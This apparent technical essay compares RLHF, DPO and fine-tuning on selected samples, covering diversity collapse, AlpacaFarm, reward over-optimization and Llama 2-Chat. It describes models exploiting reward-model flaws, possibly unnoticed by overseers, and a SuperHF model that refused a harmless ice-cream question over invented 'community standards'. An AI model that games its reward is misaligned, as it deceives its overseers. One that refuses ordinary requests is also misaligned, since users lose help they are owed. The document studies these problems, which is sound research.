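The release of text-davinci-003 in late November 2022 made a better comparison possible, since it and text-davinci-002 shared the base model code-davinci-002. In early 2023, other researchers at Conjecture compared all three on requests for random numbers, measuring variety by the entropy of the next token. On Janus's original prompt, the RLHF model, text-davinci-003, did not collapse onto 97. On a reworded request for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, though the researchers considered this weak evidence because text-davinci-002 often did not answer that prompt with a number. Across four prompts, including a Python session and a shell command, the base model was not consistently the most varied.

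They also ran the lawyer story on davinci, the base model. The narrator left in six of ten completions, three completions fell into endless repetition, and one did neither. Leaving was apparently already a likely continuation before fine-tuning. But they sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which would make any base model look more repetitive than it is, so the test is a fair check on that plot twist but doesn't measure overall variety well.

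Their proposed explanation was the KL penalty, which ordinary SFT lacks. If the reward model gives all 101 integers the same score, the RLHF optimum is the reference model's own distribution. If that distribution is uniform, switching to 97 every time would add $\ln 101$, or about 4.6 nats, of KL divergence without increasing the reward.

However, the penalty preserves only the variety that the reference model still has. OpenAI did not disclose whether text-davinci-003 had gone through FeedME before PPO. If it had, a penalty toward the FeedME model would have preserved that model's narrowness. The optimum can also be narrow despite the penalty when the reward model prefers some outputs to others. The Conjecture researchers later pointed to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in which RLHF had made the model's probabilities on test questions less well calibrated. They concluded only that RLHF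 had not been shown to narrow a model more than other fine-tuning did.

They also argued that RLHF-trained teachers probably did not cause the collapse in text-davinci-002, since text-davinci-003 did not show it. That inference is weak because text-davinci-003 came out later and could not have been one of the teachers, and an earlier RLHF model might well have behaved differently.

### Sameness that next-token entropy misses

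Gwern, whose music experiments had run into the same problem, disagreed that text-davinci-003 was more varied than text-davinci-002. In Gwern's experience, davinci was the most diverse, text-davinci-002 less so, and text-davinci-003 the least. Text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, kept producing cheerful rhyming verse even when asked not to rhyme. Gwern spent an evening on waka, a Japanese verse form, and got nothing usable from it, while text-davinci-002 varied its topics and even switched forms.

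Gwern suspected that averaging the entropy of each token could miss repetition across whole texts. A chess grandmaster playing a weak opponent may have many equally good moves at every turn, all of which lead to victory. A text can likewise have many possible next words at every point and still arrive at the same place. Christiano had described an extreme case from his time at OpenAI, in which a model trained too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment turned every story into a wedding party. The route to the wedding could vary a good deal, so the average entropy could be high even though the plot was repeated.

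Gwern proposed comparing whole texts through embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One of the Conjecture researchers had already tried this with an OpenAI embedding model and had given up, because it put similar completions far apart. Later researchers had better tools, and they generally use several at once:

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
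|---|---|---|
| Next-token entropy | How many choices are open at each step | Different wordings that lead to the same content |
| Distinct word sequences | Variety of vocabulary and phrasing | The same, since paraphrases count as new |
| Average distance between embeddings | Variety of meaning | Distinctions that the embedding network does not register |
| Contradiction score from a classifier | Whether two outputs make incompatible claims | Variety among outputs that agree |
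| Collision probability | How often two independent outputs match | Similarity short of a match, unless the measure gives partial credit |

Gwern and the Conjecture researchers may therefore have been talking about different things. Next-token entropy is the right measure for generating a random number, which is a one-token task, but a poor measure for poems.

Christiano and Gwern each pointed out that standard RLHF scores every output in isolation. A joke gets the same score the thousandth time as the first, so the model gets no extra reward for telling different jokes. The same is true of FeedME, because a labeler who rates a poem 7 out of 7 does not see how many similar poems are already in the training set.

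### Is imitation safer than optimizing a reward?

The episode became evidence in a debate about AI safety, in which some researchers argued that RLHF was a dangerous way to use human judgments and that conditioning was a better one. Conditioning a model on a high rating means sampling from its distribution over outputs, given that people would rate the output highly. Training on highly rated samples is one way to approximate this, and the formula for $p(y)$ above is exactly a conditional distribution.

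A model trained to imitate text achieves its lowest loss by matching the true probabilities, so its outputs can be understood as predictions of what a writer would say. RLHF instead rewards high scores. It effectively limits how far the model can move from its original distribution, measured by KL divergence, and training changes the distribution wherever the gain in score is largest. The argument is that these changes resemble the plan of an agent pursuing a goal in a world made of text. Such an agent might learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, and a more capable one might do so in ways that people would not notice.

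A critic replied that FeedME was the closest thing to conditioning that anyone had tried at scale, and that text-davinci-002 had still collapsed, so much that people mistook it for an RLHF model. The critic also disputed that only imitation yields real probabilities, because an RLHF-trained model also outputs a distribution over next tokens, and SFT can be seen as training an agent to copy an expert. The defender suggested that fine-tuning on a model's own rated outputs might amount to a step of reinforcement learning. The critic saw no particular reason to think so, and thought overfitting or some technical detail of the training was a more likely explanation for the collapse.

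The defender's suggestion has some merit. A filter and the RLHF optimum both reweight the original distribution, so conditioning and optimizing are less distinct than the argument implied. But a threshold caps the gain of any output at $1/w$, however high its score, and the RLHF optimum does not. That cap is the strongest part of the case for conditioning. The collapse of text-davinci-002 does not refute it, because a model can be dull and repetitive without exploiting any flaw in its judge.

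But the cap is relative to the source of the samples, and it holds only if the model fits them well. FeedME's source was a mix of already fine-tuned models, some of which OpenAI may have trained with RLHF. Samples showing any bad habits those models had learned from a reward model could enter the training set if labelers rated them 7. Samples can also fool human raters without a reward model. The episode undermined the intuitive and widely held claim that imitation leaves the rest of a model's behavior intact, but it didn't test the narrower claim about extreme outputs.

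### Where diversity falls in the training of Olmo 3

An early controlled study by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuning methods on the same tasks. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), the study found that RLHF with PPO reduced diversity in summarization, both among outputs for one prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to diversity in instruction following.

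Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of output diversity one training stage at a time. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the training data and intermediate versions. The 13 versions they tested all had 7 billion parameters and came from the same base model. The Think line learned to write out its reasoning before answering from about 2.3 million examples generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, then trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, including three generations of GPT models. Both lines then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiers. A third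 line, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers drew 16 outputs and measured their diversity as the average distance between their embeddings. The table gives the average diversity over tasks, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
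| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss came from SFT on the outputs of two teachers, which removed well over half the base model's diversity. Reinforcement learning then changed little. The figure of −38 for Instruct measures the distance from the base model, so it understates how much the data mattered. Instruct started its SFT at 38% of the base model's diversity, and further SFT on broader data raised that to 62%.

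The reinforcement-learning stage had no KL penalty, yet diversity rose slightly in one line and fell slightly in the other, so dropping the penalty is evidently not enough to cause a collapse. However, RL-Zero's diversity figure of 93% partly reflects how little its behavior had changed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time with a single answer and the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, while Think was right 93% of the time.

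Gwern's objection about sameness of theme also has a clear illustration here. On creative-writing prompts, the Think line's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories used more varied language to tell more similar stories. A judge model still preferred them to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues also computed the Vendi score, which converts the similarities among $K$ outputs into an effective number of different ones:

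$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities divided by $K$. It equals 1 if all the outputs are the same and $K$ if they have nothing in common. Over all tasks, the score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished ones, out of a possible 16.

Some of this loss is what a developer wants, because a model that stops making a dozen different mistakes becomes less diverse. To separate the two effects, the researchers measured diversity again among correct outputs only. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the fall remained. The share was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems, and less than 10% for HumanEval, another programming set. The narrowing among correct answers also makes sampling several answers less useful. Taking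 the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, since Think's answers were nearly always the same and already mostly right.

The Olmo results are only indirect evidence about what FeedME did. The teachers were other models, so this was not self-distillation, and no stage used PPO against a learned reward model. The two SFT datasets differed in more than the number of teachers, and Instruct's recovery may partly be an effect of further training on any collapsed model. Still, training a model to imitate model-written text can severely narrow its outputs, even with no reinforcement learning in that step. The people who first examined text-davinci-002 had found this hard to believe.

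### How SFT follows the diversity of its data

The experiments by Skobelev and colleagues point to the reason. They measured diversity by collision probability, the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt are identical:

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)^2$$

The inverse of the collision probability $C$ is the effective number of choices. An even spread over the integers from 0 to 100 has $C = 1/101$, or 101 effective choices. If a model gives 97 half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining numbers, $C$ is about 0.25, which means about four effective choices. The ratio of the model's collision probability to that of the target distribution, which supplied the training data, is 1 when the two are equally diverse and above 1 when the model is too narrow.

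They proved that if $p$ is the target and $q$ the fine-tuned model, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

A model within 0.01 nats of its target therefore has a collision probability within 0.1 of the target's. SFT lowers this divergence, so with enough data and a good fit, the model's diversity has to approach that of the data, either from above or below.

With little data the outcome is less predictable. Averaged over many training runs, each with a fresh sample of data, the gap for the next token splits into three parts:

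$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \text{variance} + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p\cdot b$$

where the variance is that of the fitted probabilities from run to run and $b$ is their average error. The first two parts are never negative and make the model too narrow. The third can have either sign, depending on whether the errors favor the target's common answers or its rare ones. Suppose a model memorizes ten random numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 100. It has no average error, since every number is equally likely to be among the ten, but its collision probability comes to about 0.11 on average. That is roughly nine effective choices instead of 101, and the favorites are whichever numbers happened to come up.

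The researchers tested this on four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. In one experiment, the models learned to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups would. Three of the four began too narrow, with median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on smaller datasets sometimes made the ratio worse. For the one model that started near the right level, it rose to 2.2 on an American survey before recovering.

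The other experiment used programs that people had submitted to coding sites and that passed the sites' tests. When the diversity measure gave partial credit for programs of similar structure, the two Qwen models began more varied than the human programmers and the two Gemma models less varied. SFT moved all four toward the human level, so the Gemma models became more diverse even though they were trained on data filtered by a verifier. Filtered data can still be varied when thousands of different people wrote the original samples.

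### What this implies about selected data

These findings make the training data a better explanation for text-davinci-002's narrow outputs than the choice of SFT over reinforcement learning. SFT reproduces the variety of its training data, and FeedME's data had probably lost variety both when OpenAI fine-tuned the older models that wrote most of the samples and when labelers kept only the outputs they rated 7. A small dataset could have narrowed the model further and made an arbitrary number such as 97 its most common answer. The filter alone is the least convincing explanation for the random numbers, because every answer deserved the same rating. It is more convincing for poems, where raters may prefer a familiar style. When a developer repeats the selection on the new model's own outputs, each round starts with whatever variety the previous one left.

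How much each of these contributed will probably remain unknown. OpenAI withdrew both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on January 4, 2024, so outsiders can no longer rerun the comparisons. The two models may also have differed in their data as well as their training method. Isolating the effect of the training method requires using the same human preferences for both methods, as AlpacaFarm did in 2023 with a variant of FeedME.

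## AlpacaFarm: both methods trained on the same human preferences

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford study, provided a comparison that OpenAI's two models could not, because it started every method from the same small model and trained them all on the same human preferences. Some people had questioned the importance of reinforcement learning after OpenAI disclosed that only text-davinci-003 had used PPO, since text-davinci-002 already worked well. In the Stanford experiment, PPO performed best, and a version of FeedME performed worse than the model it started from.

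### How the experiment worked

The researchers first fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model, on 10,000 instructions with example answers. The resulting SFT model wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and crowdworkers picked the better answer in each pair, for about $3,000 in total. For the final test, crowdworkers compared each finished model's answers to 805 new instructions with answers from text-davinci-003. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

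The main contestants were:

- Binary FeedME, which continues SFT on the preferred answer in each pair and ignores the other. It adapts OpenAI's method of fine-tuning on top-rated samples, and amounts to best-of-2 with a person as the judge.
- Expert iteration, here a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with a reward model choosing the best of 16 answers to each of 20,000 further instructions.
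- Best-of-1024 sampling from the SFT model, with no further training.
- PPO, which trains the SFT model against the reward model on the same 20,000 instructions, with a KL penalty.

The last three share a reward model fitted to the 10,000 human choices. The researchers also repeated the experiment, replacing the crowdworkers with 13 simulated judges that they built by prompting OpenAI models.

| Method | Win rate with human judges | Win rate with simulated judges |
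|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% ± 1.7 | 46.8% ± 1.8 |
| Best-of-1024 | 50.7% ± 1.8 | 45.0% ± 1.7 |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% ± 1.7 | 41.9% ± 1.7 |
| SFT model (the start) | 44.3% ± 1.7 | 36.7% ± 1.7 |
| Binary FeedME | 37.9% ± 1.7 | 36.6% ± 1.7 |

The margins are about one standard error, so the difference between two rows has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points if the errors are independent. PPO's lead of 9.4 points over expert iteration is far too large to be due to chance. Its lead over best-of-1024 is less certain, and the human judges' 1.4-point preference for expert iteration over the SFT model could easily be noise.

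### What the reward model added

Binary FeedME and expert iteration both apply SFT to selected samples and depend on the same 10,000 human choices, but their results differed by 7.8 points.

Choosing between two samples is weak selection, and people do it unreliably. A single crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others about 66% of the time. If a judge picks the better of two answers with probability $a$, the chosen answer beats a fresh sample with probability

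$$a\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + (1-a)\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = \frac{1+a}{3}$$

which is 55% when $a = 0.66$. Even a perfect copy of this teacher would barely improve on the SFT model.

That doesn't explain why Binary FeedME got worse. One possible reason is that the crowdworkers chose between answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, while the researchers tested the trained models at 0.7, where a model makes fewer odd choices. Many preferred answers may therefore have been no better than what the SFT model normally wrote in the test. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, got similarly disappointing results when they fine-tuned a model on preferred answers from other datasets. They thought most of those answers were better than the rejected ones but still quite bad.

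A reward model makes much stronger selection affordable. Finding the best of 16 answers by knockout takes 15 comparisons, so doing it for 20,000 instructions would have taken people 300,000 comparisons and cost about $90,000 at the rate the researchers paid. The reward model needed only the original 10,000 human comparisons. Fitting a reward model also pools the labels, so other pairs can outweigh a worker's mistake, whereas in Binary FeedME the mistake puts a bad answer straight into the training set. Expert iteration also used twice as many instructions, so the 7.8 points do not measure the value of the reward model alone.

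Dubois and colleagues concluded that learning a reward model may be an important ingredient. Their own result for DPO complicates this. In the simulated version, DPO trained on the same 10,000 pairs without a separate reward model and tied with PPO at 46.8%. The method starts from the RLHF optimum and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\ln Z(x)$$

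The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z$ cancels. The developer can therefore train the language model directly on the preferences, by minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

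The rejected answer $y_l$ enters with a minus sign, so the model learns from the contrast between the two answers. Binary FeedME doesn't use the rejected answer. The contrast may matter more than having a second network, but training on rejected answers doesn't guarantee success. The researchers also tried SFT on both answers, each labeled as preferred or not, and then asked the model for a preferred one. This method scored 32.4% with the simulated judges, below the starting model. They did not test DPO with human judges.

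### Why expert iteration fell short of best-of-n

Expert iteration trained the model on best-of-16 outputs, while the table shows best-of-1024. The difference in $n$ does not explain the gap, because best-of-16 scored 51% with human judges. Expert iteration achieved only about a fifth of best-of-16's gain over the SFT model. That fraction is very uncertain, and in the simulated version expert iteration achieved 63% of the gain from best-of-1024. In both versions, it scored three to five points below best-of-$n$ sampling.

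The lengths of the answers give a clue to what it did learn:

| Model trained on, or selected by, human preferences | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|
| SFT model | 278 |
| Binary FeedME | 371 |
| Expert iteration with $n=16$ | 458 |
| Best-of-16 | 565 |
| Best-of-128 | 680 |
| PPO after 40 steps | 683 |

Expert iteration picked up 63% of the extra length that best-of-16 added, but far less of the gain in human preference. A model can easily learn to write longer answers from the selected examples, because so many of them are longer. Choosing the best content for a particular question is harder. Best-of-16 uses the reward model to do this for every new question, while the fine-tuned model must answer without it. Length alone did not win comparisons. Binary FeedME's answers were longer than the SFT model's and did worse, and the original LLaMA model averaged 951 characters with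 a win rate of 6.5%.

The data also leave out information that the scoring produced, because the student trains on only the winning answer for each instruction, not the 15 it beat. Gui and colleagues got substantial improvements from a method that exploits the structure of the best-of-n distribution, which suggests that a model can learn this distribution but that plain imitation is a poor way to do it.

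A difference in sampling temperature may also have contributed. The researchers used a temperature of 1.0 for best-of-n, because selection benefits from variety, and 0.7 for the trained models. So even a model that had learned the best-of-n outputs well would not have matched their distribution exactly. It is unclear whether this helped or hurt, since a lower temperature also removes some bad answers.

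Perhaps the most important difference from PPO is that expert iteration trained for only one round, on samples from the SFT model. Mukobi and colleagues tested the effect of stale samples in their own version of the method by varying how many prompts they processed before each update, from one to the whole dataset. The average reward tended to fall as the batches grew, although reward-model scores are weaker evidence than human preferences. Processing the whole dataset before updating corresponds to what Dubois and colleagues did.

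### What PPO added, and how far to trust its lead

Expert iteration did not match best-of-n, and Dubois and colleagues took this as a sign of why more complex algorithms like PPO might be useful. PPO keeps sampling from the model as it improves and uses low scores as well as high ones, but their experiment does not separate the effects of these two features.

Some of PPO's lead over expert iteration probably came from length. Crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and the one with a list 69% of the time. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model named them in a sentence, while the PPO model numbered them and explained each. Best-of-128 wrote answers as long as PPO's, so length does not explain PPO's lead over best-of-n as easily. Raising $n$ above about 16 brought no further benefit. The researchers found invented facts in the longer answers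 and said it was unclear whether training had improved accuracy.

PPO was also faster once it worked, reaching its best win rate in less than two hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Expert iteration took about four hours to draw its samples and up to another hour to train. But PPO needed more adjustment, including changing how it scaled rewards within a batch and initializing its value function from the reward model. The researchers tuned the methods in simulation and then tried a range of settings on human data. The best KL coefficient for PPO was 0.02 with human preferences and 0.002 with simulated ones, so the settings did not transfer exactly.

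PPO also lost its advantage when it was trained on the standard simulated preferences and judged by people. It scored 43%, about the same as the SFT model. The evidence for PPO's advantage comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model, simple one-turn instructions and a small pool of crowdworkers. It is good evidence that PPO can get more from a fixed set of preferences than one round of imitation can, but weaker evidence of how large the difference would be in other settings.

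### Over-optimization

A full PPO run made 390 updates, but the win rate peaked after 40 to 80. The reward-model score kept rising as people's preference for the model fell. Dubois and colleagues saw the same pattern in best-of-n and expert iteration as they increased the number of samples, so replacing PPO with a filter does not remove over-optimization.

The researchers traced much of the over-optimization to noise in the labels. When the judge was a single GPT-4 prompt, which gave very consistent answers, more optimization kept helping. The simulated judges reproduced the human pattern only after the researchers flipped some of the judges' choices at random. They tested flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and over-optimization appeared at 25% and 35%. Inconsistent labels make the reward model less accurate, and a method that searches harder for high scores finds more of the model's errors.

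Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured the effect in more detail. Human labels for so many measurements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. Its preferences served as training data for smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two curves fitted the results:

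$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so performance declined less. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results from up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

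Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold score, but it peaked at a higher score. This agrees with the ranking in AlpacaFarm. It is also consistent with the near-optimality of best-of-n described earlier, because that result concerns the win rate at a given divergence and doesn't limit what a method can gain at a higher one. Gao and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the selected samples, so they have no curve for that method.

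Gao and colleagues discuss four ways in which optimizing a flawed score can mislead, and they explain the shape of the curves mainly by two of them: noise in the score and unfamiliar outputs. Suppose the score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow normal distributions, the share of any increase in the score that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

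If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of the apparent gain is real. This kind of error slows improvement but never reverses it, so the fall must have another cause. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where readers stop benefiting.

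More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In a simplified model with normally distributed quality, they proved that no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence, $\sigma$ the spread of true quality and $p$ the share of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the starting model stops paying once the labels become the limit. In the experiments the peak gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. To double that quantity from AlpacaFarm's 10,000 comparisons would take $10^{16}$. The pattern was the same for best-of-n and for a direct calculation of the RLHF optimum. Aouad and colleagues trained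 no language models with either method and used no human labels, so real training could still differ between the two.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that GPT-4-judged win rates under methods such as DPO follow the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

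### SuperHF: a KL penalty for selected samples

Mukobi and colleagues believed that the reward model was the valuable part of RLHF and that PPO might be unnecessary. Their method, SuperHF, draws 16 answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, makes one training update and moves on to the next prompt. The loss has two terms:

$$L(\theta) = \text{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

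where $\tilde p$ is the distribution of the selected samples. The first term is ordinary SFT on those samples. The second is a KL penalty, with the two models in the opposite order from RLHF. The order matters for variety. Under the RLHF penalty, a model can settle on a single answer at a limited cost. Under the SuperHF penalty, the cost grows without limit as the probability of any answer the reference model used to give approaches zero.

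Without the penalty, a SuperHF model reached the highest rewards but gave nearly the same reply to many prompts. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, one such model refused to continue on the grounds that the content violated "our community standards". With a strong penalty, the reward was slightly lower and the replies stayed almost as varied as those of the original LLaMA model.

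Gao and colleagues had found a KL penalty much less useful. In their PPO runs, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The two findings are compatible because the gold score is calculated for one output at a time, so it doesn't measure whether a thousand prompts have received the same reply. Unlike SFT, PPO also limits the size of each update. Gao and colleagues warned that their result might depend heavily on their settings.

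SuperHF and PPO both increased the reward of an instruction-tuned LLaMA 7B, SuperHF by more, and only SuperHF improved the base model. The scores came from a second reward model trained on a separate half of the preference data. SuperHF was also much easier to get working. In about 100 runs with different settings, 85% of the SuperHF runs increased the reward, compared with 15% of the PPO runs, and 37% of the PPO runs diverged. With good settings, the two were about equally stable, but SuperHF took about six times as long to train.

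The evidence that SuperHF's answers were better is weaker. With GPT-4 rather than people as the judge, SuperHF had the highest Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, among eight models. But it won only 45% of its direct comparisons with the PPO model trained from the same starting point. The 640 comparisons were spread over 28 pairings, or about 23 each, so this result is compatible with a clear advantage for either model.

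These findings need not contradict AlpacaFarm. SuperHF drew new samples at every step and used a KL penalty, while expert iteration did neither. SuperHF was also compared with a weaker PPO baseline, since most of the PPO runs still failed to raise the reward after months of tuning. And its answers were limited to 64 tokens in training, compared with 300 in AlpacaFarm, which left less room to win by writing longer answers. Most likely, repeated sampling closes part of the gap between imitation and PPO, and poor tuning of PPO can close the rest.

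Two experiments from 2026 bear on the first part of that reading, though both used automatic checks instead of preferences. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO, a policy-gradient method, on counting problems. GRPO led one round of fine-tuning by 8 to 11 points, and three rounds of sampling and fine-tuning recovered about 30% of the largest gap. *Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation* (2026) compared SFT on the best samples with DPO, which also learns from rejected samples, on turning text into speech without serious errors. SFT failed 9.6% of the time and DPO 8.3%, a difference well within the margin of error, so learning from rejected samples brought no clear benefit. Neither experiment shows how the methods rank when people are the judges, because a verifier has none of the noise that limited all of them in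 AlpacaFarm.

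## Llama 2-Chat: selected samples first, PPO afterwards

Expert iteration in AlpacaFarm used a single round of selection and a reward model fitted to 10,000 comparisons. Meta ran the same method over several rounds, with more than a million comparisons, to build Llama 2-Chat, the chat models it released in 2023. Touvron and colleagues describe five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. They used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning until V4, and after that they ran PPO on top of it.

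### How Meta trained each version

The first step was SFT, for which Meta's researchers set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and used 27,540 higher-quality ones they had commissioned from annotators. They compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's own samples and were surprised that the samples were often just as good. More human writing would have added little, so they had annotators spend more of their time comparing model outputs.

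For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers, chose the better one and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". The two answers came from different variants of the model at different temperatures, which made them more varied. Comparisons arrived in weekly batches. The first batch contained 5,561 and the fourteenth 249,356, and the total was about 1.4 million.

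Meta trained two reward models on this data, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict. Each new version of Llama 2-Chat answered differently from the last, and a reward model quickly loses accuracy on kinds of answers it has not seen. The researchers therefore collected comparisons of the latest model's answers before tuning the next version. Ziegler and colleagues had found the same practice worthwhile for summaries.

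The final helpfulness reward model matched annotators' preferences on 63% of held-out pairs. The figure was 81% where annotators thought one answer significantly better and 55% where they saw almost no difference. So among many samples for one prompt, the reward model usually scores a good answer above a bad one, but its choice among the best few is close to arbitrary. As the chat models improved, annotators rated a growing share of pairs as nearly equal.

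In the selection step, the researchers drew $K$ answers to each prompt from the most recent model, scored them with their best reward model, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answers. Each version started again from the base model, so one version influenced the next through its samples rather than its weights.

### Breadth and depth

Touvron and colleagues say the two algorithms differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling draws $K$ answers to each prompt from one fixed policy, which gives it breadth. PPO draws only one answer per prompt, but its depth comes from sampling each answer from a policy already updated in the previous step.

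During a PPO run for Llama 2-Chat, the policy that wrote the samples changed hundreds of times, whereas in a round of rejection sampling it didn't change at all. A PPO run lasted 200 to 400 iterations, each with 512 new answers, for a total of roughly 100,000 to 200,000 answers. On the 70-billion-parameter model, an iteration took about 330 seconds, so a run took between 18 and 37 hours.

Suppose, for example, that an excellent answer needs two independent improvements, and each appears in one sample out of 100. A single sample has both with a probability of one in 10,000, so a batch of 30 contains such an answer only about 0.3% of the time. But the batch has a 26% chance of containing the first improvement. Once training has made the first improvement common, later batches are much more likely to contain an answer with both. PPO can build on a partial success within hours, while rejection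 sampling can do so only in the next round.

One advantage of breadth is that comparing thirty answers to the same prompt shows directly which are better than usual for that prompt. With only one answer, PPO must rely on its value function to estimate the expected score. If that estimate is too low for an easy prompt, a mediocre answer can look good.

Touvron and colleagues note that the two algorithms differ less when the rounds are repeated. For later versions, they applied PPO to the model they had fine-tuned on selected samples, then sampled again from the result. The PPO reward was the helpfulness score, except for prompts the researchers had tagged as risky and answers with a safety score below 0.15, where they used the safety score instead. The objective included the usual KL penalty.

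### The gap between the best and the median sample

Touvron and colleagues plotted the highest and median reward among $N$ samples, for $N$ from 1 to 100, averaged over their training prompts. The maximum rises with $N$, while the median stays flat. They interpret the gap between the curves as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best sample.

If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gap is about $1.5\sigma$ for 10 samples, $2.0\sigma$ for 30 and $2.5\sigma$ for 100. Ten samples therefore give about 60% of the gap expected from a hundred.

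The gap is an optimistic estimate because the same reward model picks the best sample and measures the gain, so part of the gap comes from chance errors in its scoring. The fine-tuned model may also fail to learn what distinguishes the best samples, as happened in AlpacaFarm.

The size of the gap also depends on temperature, and the best setting changed during training. For a version of Llama 2-Chat trained on human preferences, the highest maximum reward among 10 to 100 samples came at a temperature between 1.2 and 1.3. This would be expected if training had sharpened the model's probabilities, because temperature divides the log-odds between two tokens. If training moves a choice from 80–20 to 85–15, a temperature of 1.25 restores the original odds. A developer who never adjusts the temperature may therefore gain less from each successive round.

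The sharpening depended on the type of prompt. Touvron and colleagues took ten creative prompts, such as requests for a poem, and ten factual ones, such as questions about capital cities. They drew 25 answers to each at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 and computed Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the answers share. On creative prompts, raising the temperature still increased variety in every version, much as in the SFT model. On factual prompts, later versions increasingly gave the same answer whatever the temperature.

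This is close to the behavior Christiano thought desirable, in which a model commits to one answer where only one is right. It is more encouraging than the repetitive answers of text-davinci-002, but the evidence is limited to twenty prompts and to Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording. Self-BLEU would not have detected the change in Olmo 3's stories, which became more alike in meaning even as their language became more varied.

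### How V3 got worse at rhyming

Up to V3, Meta selected answers only from the previous version's samples, so V3 learned from V2's samples alone. The models kept improving overall but got worse at some tasks. When the researchers read V3's poems, they found that it struggled more than earlier versions to make lines rhyme.

For later versions, Touvron and colleagues added the best samples from all previous versions, including V1 and V2. They report that this improved performance considerably and solved the problem, but they give no figures.

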